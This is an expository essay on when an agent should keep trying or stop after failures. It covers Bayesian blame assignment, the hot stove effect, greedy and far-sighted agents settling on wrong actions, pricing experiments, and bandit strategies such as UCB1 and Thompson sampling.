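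Suppose that a success wins a prize of 100, that the agent can win the prize only once, and that each attempt costs 1. After n failures, the expected prize from another attempt is 100 ÷ (n + 2), so after 98 failures the agent is indifferent between trying again and stopping. The chance of 98 failures in a row is only 1/99 under this prior, and the agent expects to make about five attempts in all.

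This calculation compares one more attempt with stopping and leaves out everything later. The statistician Thomas Ferguson, in *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, explains when looking one step ahead is enough. He calls a problem monotone if, once one more step is not worth taking, no later step will be worth taking either, whatever happens. The prize problem is monotone because a success ends it and a failure lowers the chance that the next attempt will succeed.

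To see why this suffices, suppose that the agent has failed 98 times and faces a deadline. The last possible attempt has an expected gain of zero or less. The attempt before it therefore can't be justified by what might follow, and its own expected gain is also zero or less. The same reasoning applies to each earlier attempt, back to the present. Without a deadline, the argument needs a further condition, which Ferguson shows is satisfied when the reward has a limit and the costs only add up, as is the case here.

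Ferguson also shows how the short view can fail when losses have no limit. In one example, an agent owes about 1, and each round the debt is equally likely to disappear or roughly double. Waiting one more round always looks slightly worse than paying now, yet an agent that waits until the debt disappears pays nothing. The short view also fails in the two-action example, where only the gains in later rounds make a test worthwhile.

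The uniform prior makes the agent persistent partly because it gives no weight to the possibility that the action never works. A success rate of exactly zero is one point among infinitely many, and no number of failures can raise a probability of zero. Suppose that the agent instead gives "this never works" a probability of 1/2 and spreads the other half uniformly. The first hypothesis makes n failures certain, while the second gives them a probability of 1 ÷ (n + 1). After n failures the probability that the action can work at all is therefore 1 ÷ (n + 2), and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

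[1 ÷ (n + 2)] × [1 ÷ (n + 2)] = 1 ÷ (n + 2)²

With the same prize and cost, this agent becomes indifferent to trying again after 8 failures instead of 98. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule with the same figures in 1932. An agent that considers only G and B would never stop trying for the prize, because an attempt is worth 10 and costs 1 even if B is true.

### Which belief should a failure count against?

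So far a failure has counted only against the action. But a plan also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the agent carried out the action properly and that its instruments work. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can show that at least one of a group of hypotheses is wrong, but not which one. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all beliefs about the world.

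Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, illustrates the difficulty with the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier kept Newton's theory of gravity and inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Observers found Neptune a year later. He also attributed an anomaly in Mercury's orbit to an unknown planet, called Vulcan, but he was wrong. The error was in Newton's theory, which Einstein's general relativity replaced.

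Bayes' rule shares out the blame according to how probable each belief was beforehand. Let h be the central belief and a the auxiliary one, and suppose that the failure is impossible if both are true and certain otherwise. Gershman takes the resulting formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

P(h | failure) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] ÷ [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

The numerator is the probability that h is true and a is false. The denominator is the probability that at least one of them is false. An agent might give h a probability of 90% and a, independently, 50%. A failure then lowers the probability of h to 82% and that of a to 9%. If the agent had been 95% sure of a, the same failure would have lowered h to 31% and a to 66%.

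A firmly held belief can therefore survive contrary evidence without any wishful thinking. But the formula assumes that if the auxiliary is false, whatever is true instead makes the failure certain. Le Verrier's undiscovered planets met this condition by design. If the alternatives to the auxiliary explain the failure less well, the failure lowers the probability of the central belief more. Gershman argues that people tend to look for explanations that make an outcome nearly certain. He cites an experiment by Schulz and Sommerville in which four-year-olds saw a cause that worked only some of the time and inferred that something hidden was blocking it.

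### When to change the method and when to drop the goal

A gardener wants to grow a plant from a cutting. The gardener believes there is a 0.2 probability that cuttings of this plant never root, a 0.6 probability that they root only in water, and a 0.2 probability that they root only in soil. The right method, if there is one, works half the time. A rooted cutting adds 10 to the gardener's utility and each attempt subtracts 1, so an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.1.

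| Failures so far | Never roots | Roots in water | Roots in soil | Best next step (chance of success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Water (0.30) |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 | Water (0.21) |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.36 | Soil (0.18) |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | Water (0.17) |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.27 | Soil (0.13) |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 | Water (0.12) |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.17 | Stop (0.09) |

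After the first failure, water still has the higher chance of success, so the gardener tries it again. After the second, soil has the higher chance. The two failures in water have raised the probabilities of "never roots" and "roots in soil" by the same proportion, because failure in water was certain under both hypotheses. Only trying soil can distinguish an impossible goal from a wrong method, however often the gardener fails with water. The gardener then alternates between the methods and gives up the goal when neither has a good enough chance of success.

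An agent can drop a goal without believing that it is impossible. Suppose that the 0.2 probability for soil is instead spread evenly over ten soil mixtures, only one of which could be right. Each mixture then has too small a chance of working to be worth trying, so the gardener gives up after three failures in water. The gardener still thinks it 58% likely that some method would work.

### When different actions fail together

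Failures of several different actions can point to a shared cause. Suppose a lamp does not light. The agent assigns a probability of 0.01 to a power cut, which would stop every appliance in the house, and 0.1 to each appliance having its own fault. A working appliance with power always turns on.

The dead lamp raises the probability of a power cut from 0.01 to about 0.09. Trying the same lamp again changes nothing, because a power cut and a broken lamp both predict that it will stay dark. If the kettle fails too, the explanation without a power cut needs two separate faults. Its weight is 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0099, against 0.01 for the power cut, so the two are about equally likely. A third dead appliance brings the probability of a power cut to 0.91.

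These failures also change what the agent expects from an appliance it has never tried. Its probability that the radio won't work rises from about 0.11 to 0.92, so the agent should check the fuse box instead of trying more appliances. If the radio did work, that would rule out the power cut. The agent can find a common cause only if at least one of its hypotheses includes it. The cause may lie with the agent itself, as when a chemist's experiments all go wrong because the chemist used the same faulty thermometer in each.

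### Why pessimism lasts longer than optimism

All these corrections require the agent to keep acting. Suppose that B is true and a greedy agent starts with a probability of 90% for G. If it tries again when indifferent, it tries the new action 2.5 times on average before it switches, and its total expected loss is 1.0. The agent in the original example, which starts at 30%, never tries the new action, so it loses 0.4 in expected reward every round if G is true.

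Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the name to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has once jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on a hot stove or a cold one. Denrell and March show that any process that repeats what has worked becomes biased against risky and novel options, which are most likely to look worse at first than they are. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces this bias because the learner abandons options less quickly, but the learner also stays longer with bad options.

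The effect also occurs when a learner samples less after bad results but doesn't stop entirely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. The expected average of all the payoffs is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with a negative average. Ten more payoffs shrink an initial average of +1 to about 0.17, while one more payoff shrinks an initial average of −1 only to about −0.67.

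The page *Hot Stove Effect* describes Dittmar and Duchin's finding that company managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later took on less debt and invested less. The effect predicts this, but career records cannot easily show whether these managers misjudged the risks because they lacked new evidence or had come to dislike risk.

A far-sighted agent is subject to the same asymmetry, though it tests more before giving up. In *Rationally Biased Learning*, Michel De Lara analyses a choice between a safe action and a risky one, and proves that an agent with a constant discount factor and an endless horizon can switch to the safe action only immediately after a failure. The agent never gives up an action whose expected reward in the current round is still higher, so if the risky action was in fact better, the agent must be overestimating the risky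 action's failure rate when it stops. In the two-action example, it stops only when it thinks the new action fails at least half the time.

### Why a Bayesian cannot expect to become more pessimistic

It might seem that an agent that knows about the hot stove effect should expect to end up too gloomy, and should correct for this in advance. An agent that conditionalizes cannot expect any such thing. Before it sees an outcome o, the average of its possible posteriors for a hypothesis h, weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is, equals its prior:

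the sum over o of P(o) × P(h | o) = the sum over o of P(h and o) = P(h)

If an agent updates by Bayes' rule, its current confidence in a hypothesis h equals the average confidence it expects to have after seeing more evidence. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. If the agent expected the evidence to lower its confidence on average, it would already have reason to lower it now. Denrell proves that the property still holds when the agent lets early results decide how much more evidence to gather, so the agent cannot expect any testing plan to shift its confidence in a chosen direction on average.

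Someone who knows whether G or B is true can predict which way the agent's belief will move on average. In the original example, with a prior of 0.3 for G, one trial of the new action brings the probability of G to an average of 0.72 if G is true and 0.12 if B is true. The agent does not know which average applies, so it weights them by 0.3 and 0.7, which gives an expected probability of 0.3, the same as its prior.

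Even so, most agents may become more pessimistic if the others become more optimistic by a larger amount. Suppose that many greedy agents start with even odds for G, and that G is true for half of them. All try the new action, and each stops when its probability of G falls to 0.1. About 56% eventually stop, while the other 44% continue and become almost certain of G. The average belief is 0.56 × 0.1 + 0.44 × 1, which is still about 0.5.

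Denrell finds the same pattern when he repeats his sampling experiment with Bayesian learners. He draws the true means from a normal distribution centred on zero, so half are negative, and the learners know this. After sampling, 53.4% of the learners believe their own mean is negative, rising to 57.7% when the payoffs are noisier. The pessimists have seen less evidence, so their estimates are less extreme than the optimists', and the average belief stays at zero.

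These agents have made no reasoning mistake that they could correct. In the group that started with even odds, agents that have stopped give G a probability of 10%, and G is true for one in ten of them.

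## How an agent can settle on the wrong action for ever

An agent that has given up the new action in the two-action example gets no further evidence about it, so if G is true, the agent keeps choosing the wrong action for ever. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out in which problems a greedy agent can get stuck this way. Economists have known since the 1970s that a far-sighted agent can also get stuck, though the risk is smaller.

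### Decoys

Slivkins and colleagues study bandit problems in which the agent has a finite list of reward models, one of which is true. A reward model assigns an average reward to every action. Their greedy agent begins with some results from earlier rounds. Each round, it finds the model that best fits all its results so far, by total squared error, and takes that model's best action.

A decoy is a false model that such an agent may never discover to be false. The decoy's best action is worse than the truly best action, but it pays exactly what the decoy predicts. If f* is the true model, with best action a*, and f is a false model, with best action d, then f is a decoy when

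f(d) = f*(d) < f*(a*)

Building a decoy by hand means picking an action that is not the best, keeping its true average reward, and lowering the reward of every better action. The table shows a decoy built this way for action 2.

| Model | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Decoy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Harmless false model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If an agent believes the decoy, it takes action 2, expects 0.5 on average and gets it. Its only mistake is about action 3, which it never takes. If an agent believes the harmless model instead, it takes action 1, expects 0.6 and gets 0.3, so it soon drops the model.

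A decoy always underestimates the best action, because f(a*) < f(d) = f*(d) < f*(a*). As in the hot stove effect, the agent gets stuck only when it is too pessimistic about an action. In the two-action example, B is a decoy if G is true, because the familiar action is best under B and has value 0.5 under both hypotheses. G is not a decoy if B is true, because an agent that believes G takes the new action and gets 0.1 instead of the 0.9 it expected.

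Slivkins and colleagues call an inferior action self-identifiable if its exact average reward is enough to show that it is inferior. A problem is self-identifiable if all its inferior actions are. Suppose the agent's list holds only the true model and the harmless one. An average of 0.3 for action 1, or of 0.5 for action 2, then rules out the harmless model and shows that action 3 is best. If the decoy is also on the list, an average of 0.5 for action 2 fits both the true model and the decoy, in which action 2 is best. A problem is self-identifiable exactly when the list contains no decoy for the true model.

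### Why decoys decide whether greedy choice succeeds

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, which means the average loss per round shrinks to zero. Slivkins and colleagues prove that the greedy agent's expected regret is sublinear, whatever results it starts with, if and only if the true model has no decoy. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one result for each action, it has a positive probability of taking the decoy's best action in every later round.

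Suppose there is no decoy and the agent has taken some inferior action many times. The average result for that action is then close to its true value. Any model that is wrong about the action has accumulated a squared error roughly proportional to the number of times the agent took it, while the corresponding error of the true model has grown only logarithmically. The best-fitting model is therefore right about this action. Because the action is self-identifiable, every model that is right about it ranks some other action higher, so the greedy agent does not choose it again. The agent may still be wrong about other actions.

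When there is a decoy, the proof identifies a run of bad luck that keeps the agent on it. In the example, the single early result for action 3 might be close to 0.2 instead of 0.8, and the result for action 1 close to 0.3. The running average for action 2 might also stay close to 0.5 from then on. The decoy then fits best in every round, and the agent never takes action 3 again. The early results and the later average involve different actions, so they are independent, and each has a positive probability of turning out this way. If both do, the agent loses 0.3 in expected reward every round.

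The theorem's lower bound on this probability can be extremely small. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) prove a much larger bound for two actions whose results carry no information about each other. A greedy agent fails if every early trial of the better action goes badly, but the probability of this falls exponentially as the number of early trials grows. Their lower bound on the probability of failure is roughly proportional to the difference between the two average rewards, with almost none of that exponential decline.

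In one model, the agents are customers who each read all the earlier reviews, choose one of two products and leave a review. No customer has a reason to experiment for the benefit of later ones, so together they behave like one greedy agent and can settle on the worse product for ever. This can happen even if they are mildly optimistic or pessimistic, or if they use Bayesian updating from independent beta priors. A minority of strongly optimistic customers helps a great deal, because they keep trying the product with few reviews.

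### Where greedy choice works

Greedy choice fails in most of the standard bandit problems that Slivkins and colleagues examine. In a linear bandit, an action is a list of numbers and its average reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. Suppose that each action is a pair of numbers, each either +1 or −1, and that the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The best action is (+1, +1), with an average reward of 1, while (+1, −1) has an average reward of 0.5. An agent that believes the weights are 0.25 and −0.25 thinks that (+1, −1) is best and expects an average reward of 0.5. That prediction is correct, so repeating the action doesn't correct the agent's false weights, which are called a decoy. Decoys like this exist for almost every choice of true weights.

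Decoys are just as common in Lipschitz bandits, where the agent knows only that similar actions have similar rewards. For almost any inferior action, there is a permitted model in which rewards peak at that action and fall away as steeply as the limit on how fast rewards can change allows. An agent that believes this model gets the reward it expects at the false peak, so it has no reason to try other actions. Almost all problems in which the average reward is a quadratic function of the action, such as a dose or a price, also have decoys.

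Greedy choice does much better when circumstances vary enough for the agent to learn without deliberately experimenting. Suppose a news site has several slots and must choose which slot's article to show each visitor. Each article has features such as length and topic, and the site doesn't know how much readers care about each feature. Slivkins and colleagues prove that no decoy exists if the features vary independently across slots and, within each slot, vary in every direction. Whatever rule the site follows, the articles it shows will then differ enough for it to learn how much every feature matters. Even slight variation is enough for the regret to be sublinear, though learning may be slow.

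The protection disappears if only one option has a particular feature and that option never changes. If a site's model wrongly predicts that readers dislike the feature, the site will not choose that option, and its other choices provide no evidence about the feature. Varied circumstances also don't help much in Lipschitz problems, because a result is evidence only about similar cases. Banihashem and colleagues mention one other favourable condition, which is a very large number of nearly optimal actions. An agent that wrongly abandons one of them is likely to find another.

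Slivkins and colleagues conclude that greedy choice succeeds only when the problem is easy. In a self-identifiable problem, an algorithm can achieve sublinear regret simply by never repeating an action once it has established the action's average reward and found it inferior.

### How much far-sightedness helps

In the two-action example, the greedy agent never tries the new action, but an agent that is far-sighted enough does. The odds of G start at 3 to 7. A success and a failure cancel out, so only the difference between the two counts matters. When failures first outnumber successes, the odds fall to a ninth of their starting value, or 1 to 21, a probability of 1/22.

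To decide whether to go on, the agent can consider a further run of trials that ends when failures have gained one more on successes. Let s be the new action's true success rate and T the number of rounds in the run. Let D be the expected value of γ^T, counting γ^T as zero if the run never ends. If the next trial fails, the run is over. If it succeeds, failures have to gain two instead of one, which contributes D². This gives

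D = γ × [(1 − s) + s × D²]

The discount weights of the rounds in the run add up to (1 − D) ÷ (1 − γ) on average. Each round yields 0.4 more than the familiar action if G is true and 0.4 less if B is true.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the run if G is true | 3.61 | 35.6 |
| Loss from the run if B is true | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Expected net gain when failures are one ahead | −0.30 | +1.14 |
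| Expected net gain when failures are two ahead | −0.46 | −0.31 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 therefore drops the new action the first time failures outnumber successes. With a discount factor of 0.99, it drops the action once failures outnumber successes by two. Planning for a longer series of trials would not change either decision, because each further run would start from a lower probability of G and be worth even less.

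It remains to find how often this happens when G is true. Let q be the probability that failures ever get one ahead. The first trial fails with probability 0.1, and then they are ahead at once. It succeeds with probability 0.9, and then failures have to gain one twice over, which has probability q². So

q = 0.1 + 0.9 × q²

The solutions are 1/9 and 1. The answer is 1/9, because successes pull ahead on average and there is a positive chance that failures never catch up. To get two ahead, failures have to gain one twice, which has probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81.

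If G is true, the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 thus settles on the familiar action for ever with probability 1/9, and the agent with 0.99 does so with probability 1/81. Their long-run losses average about 0.044 and 0.005 per round, compared with 0.4 for the greedy agent. At discount factors of 0.999 and 0.9999, the probabilities fall to 1/729 and 1/6,561. No discount factor below 1 brings the risk to zero, because some finite surplus of failures is always enough to make the agent settle on the familiar action.

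### Pricing and the economics of incomplete learning

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, brought this problem into economics. A shopkeeper who doesn't know how demand depends on price learns only whether customers buy at the price on offer. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* compares each price to an arm of a two-armed bandit. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) says Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows the optimal policy is certain to learn the truth about demand eventually. In general, the answer is no when the seller has a finite set of prices and discounts future profits.

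Identical shops can therefore end up charging different prices permanently. If many shops faced the two-action example with G true and a discount factor of 0.9, and all followed the same optimal rule, about one in nine would settle on the familiar price and the rest on the new one.

A seller who can charge any price might seem to be safer, since a small change in price is a cheap experiment. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that this seller can fail too. In his model, one of two straight-line demand curves is true, and they cross at a price where both give the same probability of a sale. That price is uninformative. Harrison and colleagues use these curves as an example:

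steep curve: probability of a sale = 1.4 − 0.9 × price

flat curve: probability of a sale = 0.8 − 0.3 × price

Expected revenue is highest at a price of about 0.78 if the steep curve is true and about 1.33 if the flat one is. A greedy seller who gives the flat curve a probability of 2/3 estimates the probability of a sale as 1 − 0.5 × price, so the best price for the next customer is exactly 1. At that price, both curves give a 0.5 probability of a sale, so the seller learns nothing from the result about which curve is true and charges 1 again.

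If this seller tries a price of 1.1 instead, expected revenue falls only from 0.5 to 0.495. But the probability of a sale is 0.41 under one curve and 0.47 under the other, so the result is weak evidence about which curve is right. Halving the price change would cut the loss to a quarter and the information to about a quarter, so smaller experiments give no more information per unit of revenue lost. Whether any experiment is worthwhile depends on how much the seller values revenue from later customers.

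McLennan proved that, for some demand curves, even a seller who follows the optimal policy with a positive discount factor may never learn which curve is true. Loertscher and McLennan (2020) add in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* that with a discount factor close to 1, the optimal price in this example must skip the uninformative price as the seller's belief changes. So enough patience can remove this trap, whereas in the two-action example it only makes the trap less likely. A shopkeeper with a fixed set of prices cannot make an experiment arbitrarily small, so each experiment may have a minimum cost that eventually exceeds its expected benefit.

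In 1988 David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer extended Rothschild's finding to fairly general sets of actions. In *Optimal Learning by Experimentation* (1991), Aghion, Bolton and colleagues studied payoffs first without random noise and then with it. They found that local features of the payoff curve, such as its smoothness, are crucial to whether the agent eventually reaches the true maximum. A simple case suggests why. An agent that knows the curve is quadratic and free of noise can work out the whole curve from three nearby trials, losing almost no payoff, but if the curve may have a separate peak somewhere else, nearby trials reveal nothing about that peak.

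Harrison and colleagues study a seller who always charges the best price for the next customer, which they say is close to common practice in companies that set prices analytically. With the two straight-line curves, they prove that this seller's belief can never cross 2/3, where the price charged reveals nothing about which curve is true. A seller who starts with even odds therefore ends up either at 2/3 or certain that the steep curve is true.

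The martingale property requires the seller's average final probability for the flat curve to equal its starting value of 1/2, so the seller ends at 2/3 with probability 3/4. If the flat curve is true, the seller cannot become certain of the steep one and always ends at 2/3. These cases contribute 1/2 to the total of 3/4. The other 1/4 comes from cases in which the steep curve is true. Those cases also have a total probability of 1/2, so the seller gets stuck in half of them.

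A stuck seller loses about 6% of revenue if the flat curve is true and about 8% if the steep one is. In simulations by Harrison and colleagues, the average loss after 500 customers was about 27 customers' worth of revenue, and it kept growing at a steady rate. They then changed the rule so that the seller charges a test price of 0.5 whenever the belief is within 0.3 of 2/3. Under the new rule, the average loss over 2,000 customers was about four customers' worth of revenue.

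The greedy seller gets stuck here even though neither curve is a decoy for the other. The curves give different probabilities of a sale at 0.78 and at 1.33, so a seller who acted on the single best-fitting curve would keep learning. The Bayesian seller instead averages the two curves and charges a compromise price that is best under neither. The theorem about decoys therefore doesn't apply to a greedy agent that averages its hypotheses. Such an agent may keep taking an action it knows is inferior under every hypothesis, because it doesn't know which other action is better.

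Loertscher and McLennan describe another way beliefs can end up at such a point. Near it, the agent's action is almost uninformative, so beliefs move in steps roughly proportional to the remaining distance. Suppose each step is equally likely to multiply the distance by 0.5 or by 1.5. The average distance stays the same, as the martingale property requires. But one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.75, so over many steps the distance almost always shrinks towards zero. They construct examples with any finite number of hypotheses, and prove that beliefs can still get stuck there when the agent gives a small positive weight to the future.

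### When learning is complete

Once an agent has stopped learning for good, it must be taking the greedy action, the one with the highest expected immediate reward under its current beliefs, even if the agent is far-sighted. If another action had a higher expected reward, the agent could do better by taking that action in every future round, even if it learned nothing more. An agent can therefore be trapped only if it is still uncertain which hypothesis is true and the greedy action cannot distinguish the remaining hypotheses.

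A far-sighted agent with a finite number of actions and hypotheses always learns the truth if no such belief exists and the true hypothesis has a positive prior. The two-treatment trial that Feldman analysed is an example, because every result is evidence about both treatments.

Harrison and colleagues consider a seller with two hypotheses about the demand curve. They prove that if the probabilities of a sale under the two curves differ by at least some fixed amount at every price the seller charges, the seller's expected error shrinks exponentially with the number of customers. In one of their examples, the demand curves are S-shaped and cross at a price of 0.95, where a sale is equally likely under both. When the greedy seller's probability for the flatter curve passes 0.54, the price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12. The price stays away from 0.95, so the seller learns which curve is right without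 deliberately experimenting.

More detailed observations also help. Loertscher and McLennan note that an uninformative action is a natural possibility when each trial has only two outcomes, such as a sale or no sale. With more outcomes, an action is uninformative only if the hypotheses give the same values for several probabilities at once, which is normally unlikely. They make an exception for actions that the agent has already taken many times, perhaps because the law required it. Experience will have ruled out every hypothesis that was wrong about such an action, so the remaining hypotheses all make nearly the same forecast for it, and the agent learns little by repeating it, however detailed the observations are.

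The agent's observations may also depend on what others want it to learn. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* analyses buyers who may reject a price for strategic reasons, and finds that the seller often does best by posting prices that reveal nothing useful.

An agent can choose correctly for ever without learning the whole truth. If B is true in the two-action example, the far-sighted agent with a discount factor of 0.9 stops testing when it assigns G a probability of 1/22. It never becomes certain of B, but it keeps taking the familiar action, which is the right one.

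### Was it a mistake to stop?

A defender of expected utility can reply that the far-sighted agent was right to stop, given what it knew. By its own beliefs, continuing would have lowered its expected utility by at least 0.30. If its prior is accurate on average, so are its beliefs, and 1 in 22 of such agents that stop is wrong.

This reply doesn't justify the greedy seller's choice, because the seller never counted the value of learning. For the far-sighted agent, whether the reply holds depends on whose future rewards count. At the same belief of 1/22, a more patient observer with a discount factor of 0.99 would expect a gain of 1.14 from continuing. Later customers can likewise regret that earlier ones always bought the product with the better reviews.

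The reply also assumes that the prior is accurate. Suppose that G is true in 90% of the problems such agents face, but they start with a prior of 0.3 for G. They stop in one-ninth of the problems where G is true, which is 10% of all problems, and in every problem where B is true, which is another 10%. Half of the agents that stop are then wrong, though each assigns a probability of only 1 in 22 to being wrong. None of them can discover the error from its own results. The same can happen to agents that consider every computable environment.

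## How bandit strategies explore, compared with expected utility

A far-sighted agent can settle on the wrong action because it stops testing once it expects too little benefit from another trial. Statisticians and computer scientists have devised other bandit strategies that aim to keep regret low whatever the true rewards are. Most of these strategies never completely stop testing.

### Exploring on a schedule

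The simplest strategy is explore-then-commit. The agent tries each action N times, then takes the one with the best average in every later round. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, shows how to choose N for two actions when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent will play T rounds. The trials lose at most N in total. After them, each average is usually within about √(ln T ÷ N) of the truth, so a wrong commitment loses about that much per round, up to a constant factor. Regret is therefore at most roughly

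N + T × √(ln T ÷ N)

A larger N raises the first term and lowers the second. If we ignore logarithms, the two balance when N is about T^(2/3), and regret is then also of order T^(2/3). The agent has to know T in advance to set N this way.

In the two-action example, only the new action needs trials. Over 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 464, and that many trials reduce expected reward by 186 if B is true. An agent that knew the new action's success rate to be either 0.9 or 0.1 could manage with 11 trials. Its expected regret would be 1.2 if G is true and 5.6 if B is true. The other 450 or so trials protect against the possibility that the two actions are almost equally good, which this agent has ruled out.

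Epsilon-greedy spreads the exploration over time. In each round, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the best average so far. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, point out that regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds if ε stays constant. With ε = 0.1, the agent picks the worse action at random in 5% of rounds and loses about 200 over 10,000 rounds, whichever hypothesis is true.

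Auer and his co-authors fix this by letting ε fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the current round. They prove that regret then grows only as the logarithm of n, provided the agent knows a lower bound on the gap between the best action and the second best. In the example the gap is 0.4, and a cautious setting of their formula gives ε = 62.5 ÷ n after the first 62 rounds. The agent makes about 380 random choices in 10,000 rounds and loses about 76. In tests of 100,000 rounds on seven problems, the strategy usually beat the alternatives when it was tuned to the problem. No single setting worked well on all seven, and a poor setting quickly made the results much worse.

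An agent that doesn't know the gap can let ε fall more slowly, as n^(−1/3), which brings regret back to the order of T^(2/3). According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), that is the best possible guarantee when exploration doesn't respond to results. The 11-trial agent shows this weakness, since it completes all 11 trials even if the first six fail, which is enough to settle its choice.

### Optimism about uncertain actions

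A strategy that responds to results can do better. Auer and his co-authors proposed one called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". The agent tries each action once and then always takes the action with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln n ÷ number of times the agent has taken the action)

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the agent takes the action and grows slowly while the agent takes others, so the agent eventually returns to every action. An action can have a high total because it has produced high rewards or because the agent has seldom tried it.

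If Δ is the gap between an inferior action's average reward and the best one, UCB1's expected regret after n rounds is at most

the sum over inferior actions of 8 × ln n ÷ Δ, plus a constant

The agent needs to know the range of possible rewards, but not the number of rounds, the gaps or a prior. The proof considers the case where every observed average is within its bonus of the true one, which almost always holds. The best action's total is then at least its true average reward, and an inferior action's total is at most its true average plus twice its bonus. The agent can therefore choose the inferior action only while twice that action's bonus is at least Δ, which limits that action to about 8 ln n ÷ Δ² trials.

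In the two-action example, the familiar action needs no bonus because the agent knows its success rate. If G is true, the new action's average plus bonus stays above 0.5, and the agent loses almost nothing. If B is true, the new action's average settles near 0.1, so the agent tries it whenever the bonus exceeds 0.4. The agent then tries it about 86 times in the first 1,000 rounds and about 29 times in the next 9,000, for a total regret of about 46.

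The logarithmic guarantee becomes weak when Δ is tiny, but each mistake then loses little reward. Slivkins shows that with K actions, UCB1's regret is never worse than the order of √(K × T × ln T), regardless of the gaps. No strategy can guarantee better than the order of √(K × T).

### Thompson sampling

An agent that uses Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933, picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. It therefore takes each action with the probability that the action is best, so it keeps trying any action that might be best.

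In the first round of the two-action example, the agent draws G with probability 0.3, and if it does, it takes the new action. Otherwise it draws B and takes the familiar action, which leaves its belief unchanged. The average number of rounds until it next tries the new action is therefore 1 divided by its current probability of G.

| Failures minus successes | Probability of G | Average wait for the next trial |
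|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 3.3 rounds |
| 1 | 1/22 | 22 rounds |
| 2 | 1/190 | 190 rounds |
| 3 | 1/1,702 | 1,702 rounds |
| 4 | 1/15,310 | 15,310 rounds |

Once failures outnumber successes, the wait before the next trial becomes about nine times as long each time the gap grows by one, but the agent always tries again eventually. If B is true, the agent makes between five and six trials on average in 10,000 rounds and loses about 2.2.

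If G is true, its expected regret is about 5, mostly because of rare runs of bad luck. Each further net failure is nine times less likely and leads to a wait nine times as long. Each row of the table therefore adds about 1.2 to expected regret, provided the wait fits into the time available. Multiplying the number of rounds by nine adds one more row, so regret grows as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

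*Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) gave the first proof that Thompson sampling has logarithmic regret in bandit problems generally. *Thompson Sampling* (Kaufmann, Korda and Munos, 2012) proved that for rewards of 0 or 1, with a uniform prior on each success rate, its regret grows as slowly as any strategy allows. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) shows that, whatever the gaps between the arms' average rewards, the regret with K arms over T rounds is at most of the order of √(K × T × ln T).

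Thompson sampling requires a prior, and a bad one can delay exploration for a long time. If the agent initially gave G a probability of one in a million, it would wait a million rounds on average before trying the new action. A UCB1 agent would try it at once.

### Paying for information about the best action

Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling are both limited to actions that might be best. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example with one prize in many possible places. In a version with 1,024 boxes, the agent may open any set of boxes each round, and it earns 1 divided by the number it opened if the prize is among them. The best action is to open only the box with the prize, so a Thompson sampler opens one box at a time and may need over a thousand rounds. Opening half of the boxes that could still hold the prize has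 the same expected reward as opening one of them, and doing this each round finds the prize in ten rounds.

Their alternative, information-directed sampling, chooses the probabilities of the actions so as to minimise

(expected regret this round)² ÷ expected information about which action is best

The information is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to minus the sum of P × ln P over the candidates for best action. The familiar action has an expected regret of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and provides no information. The new action has an expected regret of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and provides about 0.316 units of information. If the agent takes the new action with probability q, the ratio is

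(0.12 + 0.16q)² ÷ 0.316q

It is smallest at q = 0.75. The agent is therefore much more likely to try the new action than a Thompson sampler, which tries it with probability 0.3. After one failure, q falls to 1/20, and after two in a row to 1/188, so the two strategies soon behave almost alike. Over 10,000 rounds, information-directed sampling loses about 4 if G is true and 2.2 if B is true.

The strategies differ more when the agent can also take the third action from the earlier example, which always gives a reward of 0.3 and reveals which hypothesis is true. A Thompson sampler would never choose this action, and neither would a UCB1 agent that knows its reward, because the action isn't best under either hypothesis. An information-directed agent takes it with probability 0.6 in each round until it learns which hypothesis is true.

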